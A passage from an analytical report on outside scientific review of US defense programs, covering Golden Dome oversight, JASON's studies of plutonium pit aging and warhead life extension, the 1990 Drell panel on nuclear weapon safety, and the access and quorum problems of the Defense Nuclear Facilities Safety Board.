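Uncleared scientists are in the same position. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study of missile defense, has continued to assess the program publicly, including in a University of Illinois seminar, *Golden Dome* (Lamb 2026). Lamb and Grego wrote in *Golden Dome* (July 2025) that a comprehensive system was almost certainly infeasible. Uncleared scientists can calculate a good deal from orbits and burn times, which are not secret, and those calculations may well be enough to rule out the system that Trump described. Guetlein can more easily dismiss them when they are applied to the system he is building, because he can always say that the critics have the wrong design. Reviewers with access to the real design could determine whether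 he is right.

The Pentagon checks parts of the work itself. The Space Force grades the companies competing to build interceptors, and late in 2026 it dropped several that had failed an early stage, including SpaceX from one part of the competition, according to Interfax-Ukraine, citing a Bloomberg report. This process scrutinizes the contractors but does not examine whether the Space Force has asked them for the right thing. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons. The program needs both, but testing them does not resolve the problem of decoys.

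The Pentagon's independent testing office might have raised that matter, but Defense Secretary Hegseth cut it back sharply in May 2025. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing were at least part of the reason. These sources are unnamed and have a grievance, so their account deserves some caution, but a year later the lawmakers were worried enough to ask Hegseth how the cuts would affect the program.

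No review of Golden Dome by cleared outside scientists appears to be public as of early December 2026. A secret one may exist, but the program is unlikely to disclose it, since a spokesperson has declined to describe even the first stage. In November the program's deputy director said that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing the work, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). If the Jasons had studied Golden Dome in the summer of 2026, and officials took as long to release a summary as they did for the 2010 study, the public could read it in the fall of 2032, about four years after the first stage is due to be in service.

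## JASON on aging nuclear warheads

The United States stopped building nuclear warheads in 1989 and held its last nuclear test in 1992. It has since kept its warheads longer than planned and cannot explode one to check whether it still works. The laboratories that designed the warheads instead judge their condition from computer models, experiments on parts, and records of old tests. These laboratories would also get much of the work if the government decided to replace the warheads.

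Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of the warheads, and Sandia designs nearly everything else. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads. In 1993 Congress told the department to preserve the country's weapons expertise without new production or tests. This led to the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Anastasio, then director of Los Alamos, described to senators in 2010. Few people outside the laboratories know enough to dispute their judgments, but some members of JASON do.

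### Pits and margins

A pit is a sphere or shell of plutonium at the center of a warhead. Conventional explosives squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. In a hydrogen bomb, this happens in the first stage, called the primary, whose energy compresses the fusion fuel in the second stage. In a process called boosting, gas containing tritium fuses inside the pit as the chain reaction begins, which greatly increases the primary's yield. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. A large bomb can therefore lose most of its power if its primary is slightly weak.

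As plutonium ages, its nuclei decay, and the fragments knock neighboring atoms out of place and leave behind helium and other elements. Some of the displaced atoms settle back, which partly repairs the metal. The practical question is whether the remaining damage weakens the primary enough to stop the warhead from working. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, defined a warhead's performance margin as the gap between the lowest yield its primary is expected to give and the lowest yield the warhead needs from it to work. A warhead with a wide margin can lose some performance and still work.

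### Small tests and the test ban

In 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and officials disagreed about whether it should allow very small ones. JASON studied what such tests would teach. The published summary does not name the sponsor, which was probably the Department of Energy. The Jasons reviewed the test history, margins and any signs of aging for each type of warhead the country planned to keep. The study's fourteen authors included veteran weapons designers such as Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos, so the laboratories could not easily claim that the reviewers lacked expertise.

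The smallest tests under discussion would release less energy than four pounds of TNT. To keep the yield that low, engineers would have to alter the primary so drastically that they would learn little about the real weapon. Such a test could at best confirm that a warhead would not give a nuclear yield if its explosive were accidentally set off at a single point, and the Jasons saw no need to confirm that again. Tests of up to 100 tons would show part of what happens before boosting, but Drell and colleagues considered this a "partial and possibly misleading" guide to performance.

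The case for small tests was strongest at yields of about 500 tons, at which the boost gas ignites and begins to burn. Scientists can extrapolate from such a test to the primary's full yield with some confidence. A laboratory that rebuilt an aging primary could learn something useful by testing it at 500 tons, but that test would have to come after the rebuilding, perhaps decades into the ban. A few years of small tests before the ban took effect would improve the computer codes but would not directly show whether a primary rebuilt in 2020 would work. The tests would therefore be worth having only if they were allowed indefinitely, which the Jasons called "tantamount to remaking" the ban into a treaty that only limited the size of explosions. If a very serious fault appeared, certifying the repair might take tests of more than 10 kilotons, far above any of these limits.

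The Jasons preferred to widen the margins in simple ways during routine maintenance, such as changing the amount of boost gas or refilling it more often. They also wanted steady funding for the stewardship program. On those terms, they had high confidence in the warheads and thought the United States could accept a permanent ban, provided the treaty let it withdraw if an unforeseen problem threatened its supreme national interest.

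The government cleared the summary for release on 4 August 1995, and on 11 August President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. The study gave him a strong and timely technical case. How much it changed his mind is less clear, because officials had long argued over the question and a week is too short to make such a policy from scratch. The United States signed the test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

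Richard Garwin, one of the study's fourteen authors, had argued in a 1978 letter with two former leaders of the Los Alamos laboratory that the existing stockpile could be maintained without testing, according to *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), a press release from the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group. In 1987 Ray Kidder of Livermore reached a similar view in a review for Congress. These earlier views suggest that the evidence was strong enough to persuade people inside the laboratories too. They also mean that an official who chose JASON in 1995 could guess roughly what it would find.

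### How long a pit lasts

The stewardship program needed an estimate of how long pits last. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another campaign group, says the government's estimate was 45 years in 2004, and as late as May 2006 Energy Department officials were still estimating 45 to 60. Most pits were made in the 1980s or a little earlier. If they lasted only 45 years, the country would need a new pit factory almost immediately, and it had not had a large one since the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989.

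The campaign group says it asked Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico to require an independent review. Accounts differ over which year's defense authorization act contained the requirement. NNSA said it was the fiscal 2005 act, which became law in October 2004, three months after the laboratories first briefed the Jasons on pit lifetimes. If NNSA was right, Congress required a review that the agency had already begun. NNSA also wrote the questions for the review. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the unclassified version of JASON's final report on its 2006 review, lists six of them, most about whether the laboratories' research program was sound.

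The Jasons met the laboratories' scientists five times between July 2004 and June 2006. They did no experiments of their own, but they saw how the laboratories reached their estimates and most of the estimates for particular warheads. They reviewed results of old nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages, measurements on plutonium, and computer simulations of primaries with aged plutonium. To predict the effects of longer aging, the laboratories had mixed some samples with plutonium-238, which decays much faster than ordinary plutonium and so causes decades' worth of damage in a few years.

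Physicists could easily predict the change in the metal's composition because they know the decay rates precisely. Hemley and colleagues wrote that this effect alone would give lifetimes of several hundred to over a thousand years, depending on the margin. Scientists had worried more about swelling, since radiation makes voids grow inside some reactor metals. The laboratories had found no voids in aged plutonium, and there was a theoretical reason not to expect any. In metals that swell, an atom forced into a gap in the crystal expands it more than the hole left behind shrinks it, and growing voids relieve the strain. Calculations for the plutonium alloy used in pits gave the opposite result.

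The effect of aging on plutonium's strength was less well understood. Aged plutonium is stronger than new plutonium when laboratories pull it slowly, but an implosion deforms it very fast, and nobody knew how far the slow measurements applied. The Jasons praised the laboratories for estimating this effect conservatively but noted that "potentially larger effects that might act in the opposite direction" were still missing from the calculation.

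To turn such evidence into a lifetime, the laboratories compared the margin, M, with the total uncertainty, U. A warhead passes as long as M is greater than U. Aging reduces M at some rate S, and doubt about that rate makes U grow. The lifetime is the time at which the two become equal. When scientists know the rate well, this is simply

T = (M₀ − U₀) ÷ S,

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit.

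In an invented example, the initial uncertainty U₀ is 1, the initial margin M₀ is 3, and the margin shrinks by 0.01 a year, so the pit lasts 200 years. If the rate is itself uncertain by 0.01 a year, adding the two uncertainties directly gives 100 years, while combining them as independent errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 133. If M₀ is only 1.2, the same plutonium lasts 10 years by the first method and about 18 by the second. Because a pit's lifetime depends on the weapon around it as well as on the plutonium, the Jasons treated warheads with low margins separately and thought plutonium aging "secondary to the issue of managing margins".

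JASON concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" as far as plutonium aging was concerned. For the types with estimates of 100 years or less, the laboratories had clear ways to compensate. NNSA announced the results in November 2006 alongside the laboratories' own, lower figure. The laboratories put the minimum at 85 years for the majority of pits in most weapons, according to the part of the announcement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy. Nuclear Watch New Mexico and Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* both mistakenly attribute the 85-year figure to JASON.

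The laboratories had nearly doubled the old estimate themselves, and the Jasons mostly judged that the laboratories' method was sound and their figure, if anything, too low. The usual story that outside scientists corrected the laboratories is therefore not quite right. The Jasons' endorsement still mattered, because without it a critic of NNSA could easily have dismissed a reassuring estimate from the laboratories, and a supporter of a new factory could have called it provisional.

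### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The pit study was relevant to a plan NNSA already had under way to replace some warheads with a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would have wider margins and be easier to manufacture. Its supporters argued that small changes to old warheads would add up over decades without tests, until nobody could be confident that they would work. NNSA chose Livermore's design in March 2007, and physicists at an American Physical Society meeting that month debated whether the new warhead was needed. According to the society's account (APS), JASON's finding on pits had put the need in doubt.

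According to the Federation of American Scientists, NNSA then asked the Jasons to review the new warhead itself, focusing on the winning design. The Jasons thought the plan for certifying it without a test needed more work. Congress refused to fund the warhead for fiscal 2008, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2009.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico credits the pit study with leading Congress to reject new designs. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* says only that it greatly reduced the pressure for large-scale pit production. The second claim is safer, because members of Congress also objected that the administration had not explained what the country's nuclear weapons were for, and they might well have stopped the funding for that reason alone. But with pits good for a century, NNSA could no longer tell them that the old warheads were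 about to expire. In a 2008 joint memorandum, the defense and energy secretaries accepted a pit lifetime of 85 to 100 years and argued instead, according to Physics Today, that aging still made the whole system's performance uncertain.

### Extending the life of old designs

With the new warhead in trouble, a House subcommittee on strategic forces wanted to know whether NNSA could keep repairing the old ones. It asked for a comparison of the two approaches, Collina reported in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*. NNSA again wrote the detailed questions, distinguishing refurbishment, in which engineers replace parts with near copies, from reuse, in which they install surplus pits or second stages from other warheads, and from replacement with modern designs. The Jasons had access to classified design information and examined each warhead in the stockpile.

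JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009), the public summary, reported "no evidence" that changes from aging and repair had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. It said engineers could extend the warheads' lives "for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence", using methods similar to those already in use. This contradicted the main argument for the replacement warhead. Hans Kristensen and Oelrich, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called it an unambiguous rejection of claims by NNSA, the laboratories and Defense Secretary Robert Gates.

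The Jasons found that some security and safety features inside the nuclear part of a missile warhead would require reuse or replacement, but they took no position on whether those features were worth having. They did not say that nobody should ever build a new warhead. They also said that the military had relaxed its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. They attributed this to better knowledge of how the weapons had performed when new, which is reassuring about aging but less reassuring about the original estimates.

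JASON also found that the program that takes warheads apart to look for faults was "becoming inadequate", and that the laboratories risked losing their experts because funding was unstable and the work seemed unimportant. These were perhaps the most useful findings in the summary, because a reassuring judgment about warheads depends on continued inspection.

### The directors object

The subcommittee released the summary on 19 November 2009. That day an NNSA spokesman endorsed the recommendations but complained that some findings gave "a different perspective" when read without the full classified report. Representative Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, then asked the three laboratories' directors for their views. They replied in January 2010, and he published their letters in March, shortly before a budget hearing and a presidential review of nuclear policy.

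Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* quotes George Miller of Livermore as writing that, without the classified discussion, the findings "understate, in my view, the challenges and risks". Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with JASON but thought people had misinterpreted some of the findings. He added that nobody could assume future research would increase confidence in the stockpile, since it might uncover new problems. Turner's press release, reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, quotes the directors as warning that the available ways of compensating for aging "are reaching their limits".

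Hunter (2010), the director of Sandia, made the most specific objection. The Jasons had written about "warheads" but had studied only the nuclear explosive package. He wrote that the fuzes, electronics and other parts Sandia designs do age, and that this reduces confidence in them. He did not believe the stockpile could last for decades unless modern components replaced the old ones. Hunter also objected to the word "certification". Certifying a warhead means finding that it meets stated requirements, so the military can keep a warhead certified by relaxing them. He wanted a separate assessment of the weapon's true condition. His point is fair, and it applies to the Jasons' own remark about relaxed requirements.

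No written reply from JASON to these letters appears to be public. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban, responded to them in *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report*. It argued that none of the letters contradicted JASON's fundamental finding, that the directors had not called for tests or new designs, and that they had an interest in getting more money. The first claim was too generous to JASON, because if ways of compensating for aging really were reaching their limits, engineers could not rely on the same methods for decades. But Hunter disagreed with JASON less than it seemed, because the existing life extension programs already replaced many non-nuclear parts.

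In April 2010 the administration announced a "strong preference" for refurbishing or reusing warheads, with nuclear components replaced only if the president specifically authorized it and Congress approved. Ten former laboratory directors protested in May that this would stifle their successors' designers. The closest JASON came to replying was at a Senate hearing on 15 July, when Roy Schwitters, the University of Texas physicist who had led its study, disagreed with them, saying the policy included enough hard science to develop the staff. He added that the program then under way for the W76, a submarine missile warhead, combined refurbishment, reuse and replacement, so the three options were less distinct than the dispute implied. Kramer (2010) reported in *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* that at the same hearing Miller called the policy "workable" and Anastasio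 said it left him enough flexibility.

Meanwhile, the administration had requested $7 billion for NNSA's weapons work in fiscal 2011, almost 10 percent more than the year before, and promised another $5 billion over five years. The directors lost the argument about replacement, at least for a time, but got much of what they and the Jasons had both asked for on surveillance and staff. It is hard to know how much the money helped reconcile the directors to the policy.

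### The letter of 2019

Livermore announced in 2012 that pits would probably last longer than estimated in 2006. One of its senior managers was pleased that the country could avoid the cost of remaking them. Los Alamos, where new pits would be made, told Arms Control Today that the Livermore study reaffirmed the decision to pursue a limited manufacturing capability. In May 2018 the Pentagon and NNSA announced a plan to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

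Senate appropriators directed NNSA to have JASON assess its work on plutonium aging. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022), Congress wanted estimates of minimum and likely pit lifetimes. NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that this was too much for one summer, so JASON would write a letter report first and the three would decide later whether a full study was necessary. NNSA, which would receive the letter, had stepped in to save JASON's contract that spring when the Pentagon tried to end it.

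The Jasons finished the letter in November 2019, and NNSA (2020) sent it to Congress the following April. By then, experiments had detected changes in aged plutonium. The assessments did not point to any impending problem, but the Jasons warned that the laboratories might be using their computer codes outside the conditions for which the codes were valid. They plainly criticized their sponsor, writing that research on plutonium aging had "not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade". The laboratories had presented their new research plan only briefly, and the Jasons said that it "seemed sensible" but that they would need more information to judge it properly.

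In the letter, the Jasons also urged NNSA to re-establish pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. They reasoned that a factory would take so long to build that, even in the best case, some pits in the stockpile would be eighty years old before it could replace them. Eighty years was still below the minimum lifetime that the laboratories had estimated for most pits in 2006, and well below JASON's estimate. The Jasons had no evidence that pits would fail at eighty, so their advice was a precaution against unknown faults. It may be good advice on those grounds, but it supports building a factory of some size, not the target of 80 pits a year, which the letter does not assess.

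The main worry about the letter is how little information the Jasons had. There is no sign that gratitude or fear shaped it. The three-page letter replaced a study that might have estimated how long pits last, and readers remembered its sentence about manufacturing. NNSA had adopted its production plan the year before, so the letter cannot have caused the plan, but Liang (2026) writes in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the letter later served as part of the justification.

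### Pit production in 2026

Congress ordered the full study in its spending act for fiscal 2024. JASON's summary, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated 25 March 2026. JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". It expected NNSA to have new assessments of margin and uncertainty for each type of warhead by fiscal 2030. It supported production less strongly than in 2019, recommending capabilities that "may be needed" against future aging problems.

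Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) claims that the study shows little if any change since 2006, when pits were on average about twenty years younger. The summary does not support so strong a claim, because the Jasons gave no new lifetime in years and noted that some aging effects had appeared only after 2010. They also warned that some of the statistical analyses, especially those using old test data, were "difficult, and risky". The public evidence is reassuring about the pits' present condition, but it gives less assurance about the distant future than it did in 2006.

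Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes NNSA's draft environmental statement of January 2026, according to which many aging pits will have to be replaced "in the coming years". The group also quotes Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, who argued in 2021 that nobody could prove either that the old pits would fail or that they would work, so new ones should be made immediately. The group replies that aging is an excuse, because NNSA intends all the new pits for new warhead designs. But the age of the old pits and the wish for new designs are separate reasons, and NNSA could be wrong to rely on aging and still be right about the new designs.

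The ability to make new pits lags well behind the debate over whether they are needed. Los Alamos made 31 pits for one type of submarine warhead between 2007 and 2011, and Congress later required NNSA to be able to make 80 a year. In early 2026 administration officials were confident that Los Alamos could produce 100 pits by 2028. At Savannah River, construction is still at an early stage. Liang reports that NNSA's working figure for the plant's cost is $25 billion, which the agency calls a "budgetary placeholder", and that it expects to finish between late 2031 and mid-2035. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that NNSA employees doubted those dates and that the contractor's performance was unsatisfactory. NNSA has decided to seek bids for the site's next contract, but in August it extended the present one until September 2027. The Energy Department ordered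 an internal review of pit production in August 2025, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued in July 2026 to obtain the result.

### Whether Congress made the difference

The warhead studies are better evidence of independent challenge than JASON's work on missile defense. The missile defense dispute was over whether a future system could work, but in the warhead studies the Jasons contradicted a sponsor's reasons for a program it was already asking Congress to fund. In the clearest case, the 2009 study, the Jasons had full access and reached a finding that NNSA had not wanted, and a House subcommittee received it and published the summary. If NNSA had been the only customer, it could have withheld the summary until after the president's review of nuclear policy.

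Congress had less effect on what the Jasons concluded. They were confident in the old warheads in 1995, when no committee of Congress seems to have been involved. The White House wanted a test ban, and the summary was released the day after its date. In 2007 they criticized the certification plan for the replacement warhead in a review that NNSA had requested. Requests from Congress did not always lead to criticism. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *JASON on the B61 Life Extension Program* describes a 2012 review, done for Congress, of an upgrade to the B61 bomb. The Jasons were fairly favorable, although they wanted NNSA to understand what the desirable but inessential features would cost. In 2019 Congress asked for a lifetime estimate, but its own staff agreed to a short letter without one.

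A second customer mainly protects a report after it is written, and in 2026 that protection was incomplete. NNSA restricted the summary to itself and its contractors, then released it on 7 August, more than four months after its date. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says the release was a response to freedom of information requests. The full report is still secret, so outside readers can't check the summary against it. They had the same problem in 2010, when the directors could say that the classified version gave a different impression. Members of Congress with clearances could check, but they also had political interests. Turner and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman jointly welcomed the 2009 recommendations, and a few weeks later Turner was collecting objections to the findings.

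In every study, the Jasons recommended more research at the laboratories, which should temper the praise for their independence. The directors who disputed their findings in 2010 agreed with that recommendation. It was probably right, since warheads that nobody can test need people who understand them. But physicists who spend their summers on weapons science are likely to think it deserves support, and a sponsor can tolerate a good deal of criticism from advisers who also make a case for its budget. In 2026 the Jasons also called for "rigorous external peer review" of the laboratories' statistics, for which JASON would be an obvious candidate.

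## Outside review of nuclear accident risk

Most of JASON's warhead studies were about whether aging weapons would still work. Nuclear weapons can also endanger the soldiers, workers and towns of the country that owns them if they are damaged in a fire or plane crash. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a brief by a disarmament campaigner for a citizens' group, reports 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. When bombers crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the conventional explosive in their bombs went off and scattered plutonium. No nuclear weapon accident has caused a nuclear explosion.

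Two groups of cleared outsiders have examined the risk of nuclear accidents. Three physicists reported to Congress in 1990 on the safety of warheads. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988, monitors safety at the plants and laboratories that make and dismantle them. The physicists saw secret data because the energy secretary chose to cooperate, whereas the board has a legal right to see it.

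### Four pounds of TNT

A warhead's primary works only if the explosive around its plutonium pit goes off on all sides almost at once and squeezes the pit evenly. A bullet or a fall is more likely to set off the explosive at one spot. The blast then squeezes the plutonium unevenly, which in a well-designed warhead produces little or no nuclear yield.

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. If a warhead's conventional explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. Designers call a warhead that meets this standard one-point safe. The safety has to come from the nuclear design itself, without a separate device that blocks the chain reaction.

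Walske also required that the chance of a fault in the firing circuits causing a nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in each accident. To meet the second limit, Sandia developed a system in 1972 that isolates the firing parts behind two switches, called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a proper flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so the chance that both fail is below 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

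This multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. If the second failed in one of every hundred accidents that defeated the first, the combined chance would be one in 100,000, ten times the limit. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the warhead needs to fire and that heat or crushing destroys before the strong links fail. Nobody can stage a million accidents to check the result, and the 1990 panel wrote that such figures were impossible to confirm for every contingency.

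In 1990 there was no numerical limit for scattering plutonium. If a typical warhead's conventional explosive detonates, it turns the plutonium into particles small enough to inhale and contaminates roughly 100 square kilometers. If the explosive only burns, the contaminated area is about one square kilometer. Designers have two main ways of reducing this danger:

- Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident. Ordinary high explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or more. But it has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so the warhead has to be heavier.
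- A fire-resistant pit has a shell that can hold molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel, at about 1,000°C. It may fail in burning rocket propellant, which is much hotter, and it will fail if the explosive detonates. It is therefore of little use in a warhead without insensitive explosive.

### The panel of 1990

The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked Sidney Drell to organize an independent review with John Foster and Charles Townes. Drell and Foster had disagreed over missile defense in Senate testimony in 1970. Foster had directed the Livermore laboratory and then the Pentagon's research, and Townes had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. If these three agreed, officials could not easily dismiss them as opponents of nuclear weapons or as people who knew little about them. Energy Secretary James Watkins promised his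 department's full cooperation. The panel put its assessments of individual weapons in a secret section and published the rest as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (December 1990).

The panel was most concerned about two warheads. One was the W69, which lacked the modern electrical safety system. It was fitted to the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood ready near runways. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear detonation.

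The other was the new W88, the warhead of the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. It used ordinary high explosive, and to save space its designers had arranged the warheads in a ring around the third-stage motor, whose propellant could also detonate. If that happened while a crew was loading a missile, fragments of the motor might hit a warhead at several points at once, a case the one-point standard does not cover.

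The Navy had accepted this design in 1983 so that the missile could carry eight warheads to its full range. Using insensitive explosive would have meant somewhat smaller yields, about a tenth less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. Officials had judged the safety benefit of insensitive explosive insignificant because the missiles were isolated from the public during handling and at sea. The panel said too little data existed to show how well the system met modern safety standards, but it did not say the officials were wrong.

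At the start of 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical system, and only 25 percent had insensitive explosive.

### What officials already knew

People inside the government already knew most of this. By 1973 engineers had identified ways to make the stockpile safer, and warnings about the SRAM-A began in 1974. The departments did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The following year, a presidential task group under William Clark called the delay distressing. In 1988 Gordon Moe led a review for the Energy Department and wrote that "attention to safety has waned".

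Faster computers also allowed the laboratories to simulate accidents in three dimensions, and the results showed that some warheads were more likely to produce an accidental nuclear yield than the older two-dimensional models had suggested. An Energy Department official told Congress in May 1990 that the problems had come to light from 1988 onward (Los Angeles Times, 1990). That same week, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the W88 safe "when properly and safely deployed". In June, six months before the panel reported, he took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers after concerns about it became public.

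The panel added an explanation of why known dangers had lasted so long. The armed service that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee whose members included two-star officers, so he risked his career if he pressed them too hard. The Energy Department's senior weapons post had been vacant or filled by a temporary official for more than three years. When people disagreed about a weapon's safety, officials could treat a lack of evidence that it was dangerous as enough. The panel wanted the weapon's supporters to have to show it was safe instead.

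It recommended a red team for every type of weapon. Livermore would lead the review of Los Alamos designs, and Los Alamos the review of Livermore's, so the reviewers would have both the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes. Nobody who had helped develop a weapon could join its red team. If the team and the designers could not agree, the team could appeal to higher officials, up to the secretaries of defense and energy. A small standing committee of experienced civilians and retired officers would also advise the two secretaries, as a similar committee did in Britain.

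The panel wanted the modern electrical system in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. It asked for an urgent review of missile warheads, especially the W88. It also thought taking the SRAM-A off alert was not enough, because the Air Force would load it again in a crisis, when crews would be under the greatest stress.

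### What changed afterward

In September 1991 President Bush took all strategic bombers off alert, and over the next few years the United States withdrew or retired thousands of older weapons, which ended many of the worries about accidents. The Navy also stopped loading Trident missiles with their warheads attached. The panel had pointed out that this would remove the risk of a loading accident, and Drell later said there was now "no worry" about one. The panel probably influenced this change more than any other, although the Navy already knew about the problem.

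The W88 kept its explosive and its propellant. The panel had left redesign to a later review, which the Pentagon and the Energy Department carried out themselves. In March 1992 Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, told the Senate that there was "not now sufficient evidence" to justify changing either. The panel had asked the departments to give up that standard of proof. In 1993 John Deutch, another senior defense official, said that giving the W88 insensitive explosive would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. The decision may have been right, since the new loading procedure had dealt with the accident that worried the panel most. But the panel no longer existed and could not examine the reasoning behind it.

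The Air Force also declined to add fire-resistant pits to bombs that already had insensitive explosive, and its case was stronger. If insensitive explosive turns a detonation into a fire, it reduces the contaminated area from about 100 square kilometers to one. A fire-resistant pit can keep at most that last square kilometer from being contaminated. Rebuilding thousands of warheads to add the pits would also have put plant workers at risk.

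The proposals also conflicted with a test ban. Mello cites an estimate by Ray Kidder of Livermore that each warhead design would need about three nuclear tests for a fire-resistant pit and six for insensitive explosive. The panel, which Congress had asked about safety, did not take this testing into account. Drell did later, in an article with Bob Peurifoy, a former Sandia engineer. They thought a worldwide ban would do more for nuclear safety than improving part of the American arsenal, and they advised against altering the nuclear device inside a certified warhead. If the Trident still needed work, the Navy could shield the motor, change its propellant, or remove the third stage and carry four warheads instead of eight.

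### A board with a legal right of access

The energy secretary both runs and regulates the government's nuclear weapons plants. By the late 1980s, many people doubted that the Energy Department was protecting workers and the public, so Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (Sosson, 2026). The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party (DNFSB). Cleared engineers do most of the board's work, and some are based at the larger sites as resident inspectors.

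The board has the access of an inspector, but it can only advise and cannot fine a contractor or close a building. The law, as quoted in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), requires the energy secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, personnel and information "the Board considers necessary". So the board decides what it needs to know, while in a JASON study that is mostly up to the sponsor. The secretary can still withhold information from an individual who lacks a clearance or doesn't need it for their work. Twice a year the board tells Congress which of its written requests the secretary has refused.

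If the board finds a serious problem, it can send the secretary a formal recommendation and publish it. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it. If the secretary accepts it, the department draws up a plan to carry it out and reports its progress to Congress every year, most recently in Department of Energy (2026).

In October 2009, for example, the board issued a recommendation about the plutonium building at Los Alamos, where the laboratory makes pits. It had found that a strong earthquake followed by a fire could expose people outside the laboratory to more than 100 times the department's guideline of 25 rem. Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in February 2010. The laboratory removed material that could burn, put plutonium in stronger containers, set electrical power to shut off in an earthquake, and reinforced parts of the structure. Its new estimate of the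 dose was below the guideline.

The board then checked that estimate and found in 2012 that it was far too low. POGO used the finding to argue to a House subcommittee that the weapons laboratories needed more outside oversight. The building is safer than it was in 2009, but it was still on the board's agenda in October 2025, when the board sent the department another report on it (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). A temporary panel would have finished its work with the secretary's acceptance, or at the latest with the laboratory's reassuring estimate.

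Recommendations about rules can take even longer to carry out. In 2020 the board recommended that the department strengthen its nuclear safety requirements. In January 2026 the board told Congress that the department was late on work it had promised in response (DNFSB (2026)).

### The order of 2018

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued a new order on how its staff should deal with the board. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors. This was a serious restriction because contractors run the weapons sites and employ nearly everyone who handles plutonium there.

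At a public hearing in August, the board's staff testified that they had had trouble obtaining information since the order took effect, including material on a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and documents about safety problems in the plutonium building (Insurance Journal, 2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and said they meant to preserve the board's access. The staff's evidence was more convincing because they named what they had failed to get, while the officials mostly described their intentions.

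Congress sided with the board in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, strengthening its legal right to information from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". In 2022 the board and the department also signed a memorandum of understanding. But GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the 2020 act also stopped members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases. That made it easier for the board to run out of members.

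### One member left

The board needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it after the Senate confirmed Patricia Lee in July 2024, and lost it again in early 2025 when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the board had not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, so presidents of both parties share the blame. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended on 18 October 2025, and Lee has been the only member since.

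GAO warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer the department only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. The secretary never had to follow the board's recommendations, but the board lost its power to make him answer them in public. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department.

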